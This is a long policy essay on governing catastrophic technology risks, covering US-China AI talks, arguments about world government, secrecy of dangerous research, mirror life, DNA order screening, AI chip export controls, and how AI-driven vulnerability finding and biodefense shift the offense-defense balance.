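No government has agreed to anything like this. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-expert scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They can assess and discuss evidence, but they have no inspectors and no power to limit AI training. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

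The United States and China went somewhat further with each other in September 2026, when they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), calls it simply a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, and says the two sides also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also planned to share methods for testing AI, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

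President Trump and President Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

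An incident channel is a modest step, but it could prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The American and Soviet governments set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons nine years later. Governments may not have that much time with AI, given how quickly models' hacking ability grew in 2026.

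In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal department for AI. An American ban could not bind developers in other countries, but it would remove one obstacle to a treaty, because the United States would no longer be asking others to give up something it was still building.

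### A world authority that nobody could replace

Bostrom concedes that the capture of a world government could mean "game over for political progress". The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that past totalitarian regimes softened partly because founders died and less committed successors took over, as happened after Stalin and Mao, and partly because their people and leaders could see that other countries were freer and richer. Under a world government there would be no other countries for comparison, and new technology might solve the problem of succession, for example by extending a dictator's life.

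Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. These numbers are guesswork, as he said, but they allow a rough comparison. Suppose a world government would certainly prevent civilizational devastation but would add a 25% chance of lasting tyranny. If the tyranny would be twice as bad as the devastation, the world government would be worth having only if the chance of devastation without it were above 50%. Someone nearly certain of the vulnerable world hypothesis might accept that trade, but someone who gave it a 20% chance should not.

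The argument is much weaker against a treaty that covers only AI chips, because such a treaty would leave nearly 200 countries with their own governments and armies. The danger would return if the treaty's inspectors gradually gained wider powers, or if one country took control of them.

Maxwell Tabarrok makes a broader case against world government in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. He points out that states caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodians. Many of the worst killings took place within a single country, so abolishing borders would not have prevented them and would have left the victims nowhere to flee.

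Tabarrok also expects a world state to make technology more dangerous. To keep control, it would suppress dissent and hold back inventions that might shift power to anyone else, including some that could protect people. It would also look for new weapons to use against rebels, and so would be searching for black balls. Having the power to solve a problem would not guarantee that the state used it. Many governments could tax pollution at home but subsidize fossil fuels instead.

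A commenter replied that Tabarrok had missed an assumption in Bostrom's analysis. A technology that creates a Type-1 vulnerability devastates civilization by default, so ordinary protection such as masks must already have failed. Tabarrok conceded that some of his wording was loose but answered that much better vaccines or protective equipment could still remove the danger. Each is partly right, since such a defense would end the vulnerability, but something else has to stop the attackers until someone invents it.

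The history of state killing comes from a time when only states and armies could kill millions, so while it is good evidence that a world state would be dangerous, it tells us little about how many people would die if individuals gained the same power. Tabarrok thinks that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that a moderate increase in international policing of the riskiest technologies might help. He mainly worries that the least dangerous people are the most likely to obey such rules. For example, a ban on a cheaper way to enrich uranium would stop General Electric from using it to fuel power stations but might not stop North Korea from using it to make bombs.

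### Existential security

The political scientist Nathan Sears proposed a way for states to cooperate without being replaced by a world government. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) contrasts three ideas of security. National security protects a state, human security protects individuals, and existential security protects humankind from dangers of its own making. Sears warns that national security thinking can make these dangers worse. For example, a government that sees AI mainly as a way to beat a rival has a reason to build it faster and share less about its risks.

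In Sears's framework, protection comes from mutual restraint and from resilience, the ability to withstand a disaster and recover. He gives the main responsibility to states and global institutions together, and wants them to plan across generations. This asks less of states than a world government would, but it leaves each of them free to refuse.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in a response also titled *Existential security*, welcome the attempt but distrust the word "humanity". Governments have long used security to justify emergency powers, and someone has to decide what threatens humanity and what to do about it. They warn that the result could be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Almost anything could contribute to some future risk, so emergency powers against risks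 could spread much further than those against threats.

An AI halt could have this effect. If it began today, American and Chinese companies would still have the strongest models, and other countries could not legally catch up. Hobson and Corry's objection is a good reason to give those countries a share in writing the rules and in the benefits of existing models. It is a weaker argument against having rules at all, because without them the most powerful states could build whatever they liked and impose the risk on everyone else.

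Lewis-Jones, who applies existential security to nuclear weapons, thinks the approach will fail unless states see it as part of their own national security. He favors "common security", in which rivals cooperate to keep themselves safe. On that view, an agreement to keep dangerous AI away from lone attackers is more likely to succeed than one to stop the race between the United States and China, because both governments would lose from an engineered pandemic.

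The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on it in the 1960s, while they were still building up their own arsenals, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Nearly every country has joined, and only a handful have built nuclear weapons since. Hobson and Corry's objection applies to this treaty too, because it recognized five states as nuclear powers and required all other members to do without the bomb.

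## Can dangerous knowledge and materials be held back?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked as well as it has partly because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can track. Governments have tried to restrict other things an attacker might need, such as scientific results, synthetic DNA and AI chips. If restrictions like these could cover every dangerous technology, there would be much less reason to consider mass surveillance.

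Bostrom doubts that dangerous knowledge and materials could be held back. Stopping technological development altogether would mean ending almost all inventive activity everywhere, which he considers unrealistic. He thinks it would also be an existential catastrophe in its own right, because humanity would stagnate permanently.

Bostrom wants researchers to give up some especially dangerous projects. His clearest example is enriching uranium with lasers, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but could also let a country make bomb material in a smaller plant that uses less energy. He thinks the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder and more expensive. He is also suspicious of tools that let amateurs do biology that once required a professional laboratory, and he doubts that glow-in-the-dark houseplants are worth the risk.

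Bostrom argues that a scientist's work must bring an invention forward at least a little, even if somebody else would have invented it without her, because otherwise she is wasting her time. If she holds back, even a short delay can matter. If a technology carried a 1% chance per month of killing 1.2 billion people until someone developed a defense, delaying the technology by one month, without delaying the defense, would save 12 million lives on average.

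Holding back knowledge and materials mostly just delays misuse, since secrecy and confiscation both fail in a case like Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. Bostrom also sees two weaknesses in existing laboratory security. Countries don't coordinate their rules, so an attacker can look for a country where they are lax. The rules also mainly protect samples of dangerous microbes, even though information and equipment increasingly matter more.

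### How do you warn people about a secret?

Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information. His fictional Szilard faces one, because he can't persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret.

The real Szilard had some success with secrecy. In 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish their work on nuclear fission. Some refused because they wanted the credit or believed that science should be open, and a French team published evidence that a chain reaction was possible. American physicists did withhold later results, including measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, concluded that it was unsuitable, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission,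 guessed from their silence that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

Secrecy backed by law also failed in the case of *The Progressive*, the magazine that worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates. American law treats all information about nuclear weapon design as classified until officials release it, no matter who came up with it. In 1979 the government obtained a court order against publication, but it dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material. By suing, the government had also suggested that the magazine had the physics roughly right.

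In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out important details but later changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Supporters of publication argued that openness would let more people work on countermeasures. Bostrom thinks the public argument may have drawn more attention to the results than simply publishing them would have.

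He adds that journals could not suppress a paper even if several of them agreed to. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse. If twenty journals each had a 90% chance of rejecting a dangerous paper, there would be an 88% chance that at least one accepted it, and the author could always post it online. However, we would expect to hear mainly about the failures, because secrets that scientists kept would not appear in the public record.

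Someone giving a warning can try to describe the harm and leave out the method. This works well only if the method is hard to work out. In the easy nukes scenario, saying that household materials can make a nuclear bomb would lead thousands of people to experiment. A public warning helps an attacker much less if the dangerous technology would still take many years and a lot of money to develop.

### Mirror life

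Mirror life is a recent example of such a warning. Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms. Natural organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution couldn't produce one from existing life because every such molecule would have to flip at once.

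Scientists at first considered mirror life's expected isolation from natural life a safety feature. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church presented it in their book *Regenesis* as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to a team that planned to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

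The same mismatch is now the main reason for concern. Immune systems recognize bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that keep natural bacteria in check might miss them too. Mirror bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. Most existing antibiotics would not work against them. WHO thinks scientists could probably develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but that protecting every other affected species would likely be impossible.

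The biochemist Kate Adamala had herself worked toward creating mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists, including Church, published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). The paper urged that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

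Several institutions responded over the next two years. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026). UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Britain's main public research funder went less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports. In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for "red lines" well before anyone could make a mirror organism.

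All of these were recommendations or guidance. The strongest measure so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms on July 20, 2026. The restriction appears in a footnote to a wider ban on research that makes biological agents more dangerous. It does not cover privately funded research, which could be stopped only by a new law. The policy also allows purely computational work, such as designing an organism in software. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the wider ban would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. That objection is stronger against the ban on altering natural viruses, which defensive research sometimes requires,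 than against the ban on mirror life.

### Did scientists recognize a black ball in time?

Mirror life is good evidence that scientists can recognize a plausible black ball before anyone draws it. WHO reports an estimate that the ability to create mirror life is probably at least a decade away, and researchers have already argued against creating it. This fits Bostrom's amended urn metaphor, in which people can feel a ball's texture before drawing it, and is a counterexample to the version in which every color comes as a surprise.

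However, nobody knows whether mirror life is a black ball. According to MacKenzie and colleagues, experts at a British government meeting in January 2025 noted that many of the risks would remain poorly understood unless someone created it. *Microbial Primer* suggests safer, indirect tests, such as measuring how well ordinary bacteria grow on mirror-image nutrients. If they grow poorly, mirror bacteria would probably struggle to grow on natural nutrients.

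Scientists also discussed the danger of mirror cells informally for decades, but nobody assessed it thoroughly until such cells began to look feasible. One reason for the delay may be that the danger comes from combining two fields. BBC Science Focus describes one group of researchers making mirror molecules, which could become useful drugs, and another trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. Together, their work could make a mirror cell possible even if neither group does anything alarming.

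Mirror bacteria were also unusually easy to give up. They might be used to make mirror-image drugs, and *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* notes that most of the discussion has been about their dangers. But WHO sees few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity, because chemists could probably make enough of the molecules without the bacteria. Unlike AI, mirror bacteria also have no large industry that depends on them and no government that thinks it will lose a war without them.

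It is harder to decide which earlier steps to give up. Some scientists would stop before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, the machinery that would make mirror proteins. Stopping that early would leave a larger safety margin but could also block useful medical research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, then considering regulation of the technologies that would make mirror bacteria possible. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warns that if these technologies keep improving, mirror life will become cheaper and simpler to make, and more people will be able to try.

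One success is also weak evidence about the dangers scientists have missed. Suppose the urn contained ten black balls and researchers had a 90% chance of recognizing each one in time. They would have only about a 35% chance of recognizing all ten.

### Checking orders for DNA

A laboratory that needs a particular stretch of DNA usually orders it from a company, as the Canadian team that rebuilt horsepox did. The company can compare the order with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the American system back to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from synthetic material. Screening was voluntary at first, and companies were using special software for it by the mid-2000s.

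On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy, which will take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes who has to check what:

- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of genetic code. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
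- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test whether the screening software catches them.
- Benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside a customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that approved software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

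Screening is a condition of receiving public money in the United States, but the country still has no law that requires every supplier to screen. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

Private buyers are therefore the largest gap in the American system. A supplier that sells only to them can skip the checks and undercut its competitors. An attacker needs only one such supplier, just as an attacker who wants help from AI needs only one careless developer. Suppliers that already screen would benefit from a rule that binds everyone. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress for such a rule in June 2026. Bills are pending in both chambers,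 but even a universal American law would not cover foreign companies selling to foreign buyers.

Screening works best against pathogens that scientists already recognize as dangerous. It works less well against unfamiliar designs, including those that an AI system helped create, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the government to test screening software against them. Despite these gaps, screening is a good example of targeted restraint. It adds an obstacle for attackers, leaves nearly all researchers free to work as before, and is much less intrusive than monitoring everyone who might own basic lab equipment.

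### Rationing AI chips

Advanced AI chips are also a promising target for restriction, because few companies can make them and developers need them in very large numbers. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies legally avoided the limits by renting computing power from data centers in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 tries to close this gap by requiring licenses for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month.

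The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. If a company goes from releasing a model every six months to every twelve, the average age of its newest model rises from three months to six, which is a useful but fairly short delay.

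China's own chips can replace only part of the supply. Epoch AI estimated in November that a Huawei data center, one of China's largest for AI, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. But earlier controls had not kept Chinese developers far behind. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Raschka calculated that the best one was only about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. This does not show that the controls failed, because the gap might have been smaller without them.

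Chip controls slow training much more than the use of a finished model. Suppose a developer needs 30,000 chips for 100 days to train a model. With 3,000 chips, the same run would take 1,000 days, and the model would be out of date before it was ready. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and an attacker can rent them. TechNode reported in December that Huawei's chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. A shortage of chips could still limit how many customers a Chinese company serves.

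Chip controls therefore matter against a lone attacker mainly because they may delay the next, more capable open-weight model. They don't affect models that people have already downloaded, and the November rule does not stop American developers from publishing weights.

### Mapping what people could invent

Ćirković wants governments to use his proposed map of the "tech tree" to steer research away from dangerous technologies. He argues that Bostrom's main remedies, surveillance and policing, come too late because they control how people use a technology that already exists. He considers the undirected way people choose what to invent a kind of anarchy, and thinks reducing it would make the world safer without surveillance.

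The map would draw on methods that forecasters already use, including expert surveys, patent analysis and computer simulations. Ćirković suggests combining them with a scoring system that can handle vague information and conflicting goals, as one team did for the aerospace industry. He takes his picture of the finished map from Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, in which a complete database shows which other technologies each invention requires, and "tech locks" keep every community at the level of technology it has chosen. He admits that real research is far from this.

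The map might be impossible to draw. Mirror life shows that a danger can come from a combination of technologies, and a list of 1,000 technologies contains about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Ćirković himself raises the objection that an invention nobody has predicted probably has only weak links to existing knowledge. He adds that some dangers may work through society, such as a brain technology that distorts public debate, and that these would be even harder to foresee. He replies that skeptics bear the burden of proving the map impossible. That seems backwards, since people who want public money for a map should first show that it would find real dangers.

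A partial map of the tech tree is more realistic than a complete one. The mirror life assessment covered one small branch and drew on several fields, from immunology to ecology. Similar studies of other branches could be worthwhile even if nobody combines them.

Mapping could also be dangerous, a problem Ćirković does not discuss. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by producing information hazards. With a good map of black balls, terrorists and weapons programs would know which research to pursue. Keeping the map secret would bring back Szilard's problem, because funders and laboratories would need to know what to avoid, and a sudden ban on some obscure subject would make people wonder why.

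Researchers could publish a general list of dangerous areas without describing the methods involved. That would be fairly safe for something like mirror life, which would still take years of expensive work to create. But for something like an easily made nuclear weapon, knowing where to look might be all an inventive student needed.

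## Can defenses keep pace with easier attacks?

Restrictions on DNA, AI chips and dangerous research mostly delay attackers. If defenders use the delay to make an attack harmless, the vulnerability ends without surveillance of the whole population. Whether they can depends on the offense-defense balance, which compares the resources needed to cause a harm with those needed to prevent or absorb it.

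Scholars of war often express the balance between offense and defense as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defenses that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border does little, because an invader can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

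### Finding nearly every flaw

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in hacking. Suppose a program has N flaws, an attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D. Each flaw the attacker finds has a (N − D)/N chance of being one that the defender missed, so the expected number of flaws the attacker can use is

A × (N − D) / N

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Flaws only the attacker knows |
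|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 85 | 13 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding software flaws, attackers benefit at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but defenders benefit once they have found most of the flaws. AI models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). If real software resembled the test and both sides used the same models, attackers would now be slightly worse off than at the start of 2025.

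The model assumes that the two sides discover flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that defenders repair a flaw as soon as they find it. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better, but only when they make repairs quickly. AI tools may make this overlap more common. From January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, according to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) attributes the change to AI making it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

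Defenders also have to look for flaws, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses. If an attacker finds 85 flaws and a small hospital's software supplier finds 10, the attacker can still use about 77. Searching no longer takes much skill. Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how he used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 websites use. It took him six hours. He reported the flaw, but a criminal could have exploited it.

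### What early access achieved

The best evidence so far on whether a head start helps defenders comes from Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these companies with Chinese and Russian technology companies that Anthropic's rules excluded. Relative to the excluded companies, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they took no longer to fix them. Outside researchers, who earn rewards for finding flaws, moved on to other companies' software, so those companies may have benefited too.

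The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell from 1.4% to 0.5%, but most of that fall could be due to the larger number of disclosures. At those rates, a company that went from 1,000 disclosed flaws to 2,500 would have about 13 exploited flaws instead of 14. Mosk found no change in the number exploited when he compared the companies with other large non-Chinese ones. The extra disclosures therefore don't seem to have helped attackers, but it is less clear that they prevented many attacks. Mosk also could not observe whether customers installed the repairs.

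Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has a larger backlog. By November 2, Anthropic had counted 37,966 possible flaws from the project, made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The number of repairs is low partly because Anthropic's public list leaves out those that partners such as Microsoft make to their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by the end of November the count had risen to 629 repairs out of 5,087 flaws (12%) in 680 open-source projects.

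Defenses are limited by how quickly people can review possible flaws. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, checked 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

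AI can both find software flaws and write repairs for them. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Someone still has to check that a repair doesn't break anything and install it on every affected machine, which can take years for hospital equipment or power stations.

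### Protecting billions of people

A company can write a software repair once and send it to millions of computers at almost no extra cost, whereas a vaccine has to be injected into people one at a time. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) discusses the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing a software flaw can help defenders, because it prompts programmers to fix the code. Publishing a way to make a virus more contagious prompts no comparable fix.

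Scientists designed a Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but regulators did not authorize one for general use until December. A year later, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that the vaccines still prevented about 14 million Covid deaths in their first year. The American program to speed them up cost roughly $18 billion, which was good value. Governments and vaccine funders now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would be much faster, but an outbreak that doubled every week would grow from 100 cases to 2 million in that time.

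Other defenses can start working sooner. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered boosters to children across the city before anyone was known to be paralyzed. The American sewage monitoring network has cost about $125 million a year, or less than 50 cents per resident. But most such monitoring tests for particular known pathogens, so an engineered pathogen could go undetected until people fell ill. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could catch unfamiliar pathogens, but it would cost more.

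Clean indoor air works against any airborne pathogen, including one nobody has identified. During a measles outbreak in Philadelphia in 1941, about 13% of susceptible children in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps caught the disease, compared with 54% in classrooms without them. Later trials found much smaller effects, probably because children also infected each other on buses and at home. A portable filter for a classroom costs a few hundred dollars, but protecting a city would mean cleaning the air in most of the rooms where people meet.

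Protective equipment depends even more on people using it. In a trial with about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, free masks and encouragement raised proper mask use from 13% to 42% and cut confirmed symptomatic Covid infections by about 9%. Tight-fitting respirators filter far better than the masks in that trial. Reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion at $30 each, and could keep food, water and power available during a pandemic much worse than Covid.

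Partial defenses can combine to end an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and clean air, respirators and early isolation each cut transmission by a third. Each person would then infect about 0.9 others, and the outbreak would shrink. If each person would normally infect ten others, the same measures would reduce that to about three.

### Building protection first

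Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The order matters even if people will eventually invent every possible technology, because a defense that arrives before the weapon leaves no period of danger. If the defense can't come first, shortening the time between the weapon and the defense still helps.

It can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. A model that finds software flaws, for example, helps both companies and criminals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI for defense may speed up attacks too. Air filters and respirators are safer investments because they offer attackers little.

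Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has turned a similar idea into a program he calls d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for technologies that make defense easier without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks these aims support each other, because people may accept a strong ruler as their protector when attack is easy, and better defenses reduce that need. He also argues that a central authority can itself be dangerous, and criticizes the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

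He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which pocket devices detect the virus in the air. About 60% of people put on a mask when their device beeps and stay home if they test positive. Because buildings already filter their air heavily, this is enough to end the outbreak. The story illustrates how defenses could work together without forcing people to take part, but it is not evidence that they would.

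Buterin finds one critique most compelling, that AI may advance too quickly. If superintelligence is only a few years away, there may be no time to build all these defenses, and governments will have to slow dangerous AI as well. His first answer is legal liability, which would extend to owners of equipment that an AI system hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, giving them a reason to secure it. If that isn't enough, he proposes that governments prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. Even d/acc would therefore rely on central control in an emergency, though no single body could keep the chips running by itself.

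*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a LessWrong post, expresses doubt that the program would last, because it depends on people continuing to build and admire defensive technology long after its founders are dead, even when other technology pays better.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that governments should plan for dangerous AI capabilities to spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she writes that although the most advanced models are always expensive to train, any fixed level of ability rapidly gets cheaper to achieve, and a terrorist doesn't need the most advanced model. Keeping a dangerous level of ability out of reach forever would be like controlling nuclear weapons in a world where bombs needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large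 plot of land.

She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do, and can repair software, stockpile protective equipment and build vaccine factories. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, and forecasters by predicting a capability before it arrives.

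Suppose that 6,000 people gain the ability to carry out an attack T months after a leading developer first has the capability, and that each has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of carrying one out successfully. Together they create a risk of about 1% a month until a defense is ready. Defenders start work when the capability first appears and need D months, so people are exposed for D − T months.

| Attack spreads after (T) | Defense ready after (D) | Months exposed | Chance of an attack |
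|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 36 months | 30 | 26% |
| 12 months | 36 months | 24 | 21% |
| 6 months | 24 months | 18 | 16% |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 | 11% |
| 24 months | 24 months | 0 | 0% |

Delaying the attack by a month reduces the risk exactly as much as finishing the defense a month sooner, until the defense is ready by the time the attack spreads. Delay helps only if defenders use the time to prepare. If they started only once the attack had spread, people would be exposed for the full 36 months, and the risk would be 30% however long T was. A faster defense may also be useful more than once, since a vaccine factory can make vaccines against several diseases, while developers have to delay each new capability separately.

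An obvious objection to Toner's strategy is that the buffer is now only about three months, judging by the gap between the best open-weight and closed models, and few governments could even approve a new vaccine factory in that time. Toner also doubts that her strategy would be enough if AI advanced very quickly and several new threats arrived together. Her best answer to the objection is forecasting. In 2025 she already thought AI was clearly going to help novices trying to make known pathogens, and a government that had started preparing then would have had well over a year by now.

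### Resilience and restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, are more skeptical of restrictions. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that policy should center on resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. A request that a model write a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the theft whichever model wrote the message. Restricting access also leaves society badly exposed if someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one.

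Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Free tools have for years searched software for flaws far faster than people can, and they became mainly defensive because programmers could run them on their own code. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software but later gave up, and online banking now depends on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet was painful, with teenagers able to knock major websites offline, and that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run.

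Their examples come from harms that society survived and could learn from, which might not be true of a devastating pathogen. They reply that existing protections against bioterrorism, such as controls on dangerous materials, also work when the attacker uses AI. That is true of each attack, but AI could increase the number of attacks. If protections stop 90% of attempts, at least one of ten attempts would probably succeed, so protections that are adequate today could become inadequate even if they still stop the same share of attempts.

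*AI is not normal technology*, another LessWrong post, objects that a technology can differ from earlier ones even if its effects are gradual at first. It nevertheless says Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because defenders cannot safely slow down while attackers speed up.

Governments can combine restrictions with adaptation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends adaptation as a complement to restrictions, which become less practical as more developers build advanced models. In the example above, a government that raised T from 6 months to 12 and cut D from 36 to 24 would reduce the risk from 26% to 11%, a larger reduction than either measure would achieve alone.

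### Who pays?

Much of this protection is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay. Suppose a $300 air filter would save a restaurant $100 and prevent $900 of illness among customers and the people they would have infected. The city would gain much more than the filter costs, but a restaurant that cares only about profits won't buy it. Nielsen thinks markets undersupply safety for this reason, and notes that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to make protective technology profitable.

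He suggests taxing AI companies for the harm they cause others, including harm from open models they release. He also raises the idea of an "AI danger tax" on future harm, similar to a carbon tax. If releasing a model added a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the tax would be $100 million a year. The government could spend the money on defenses, and the company would have a reason to make its model safer.

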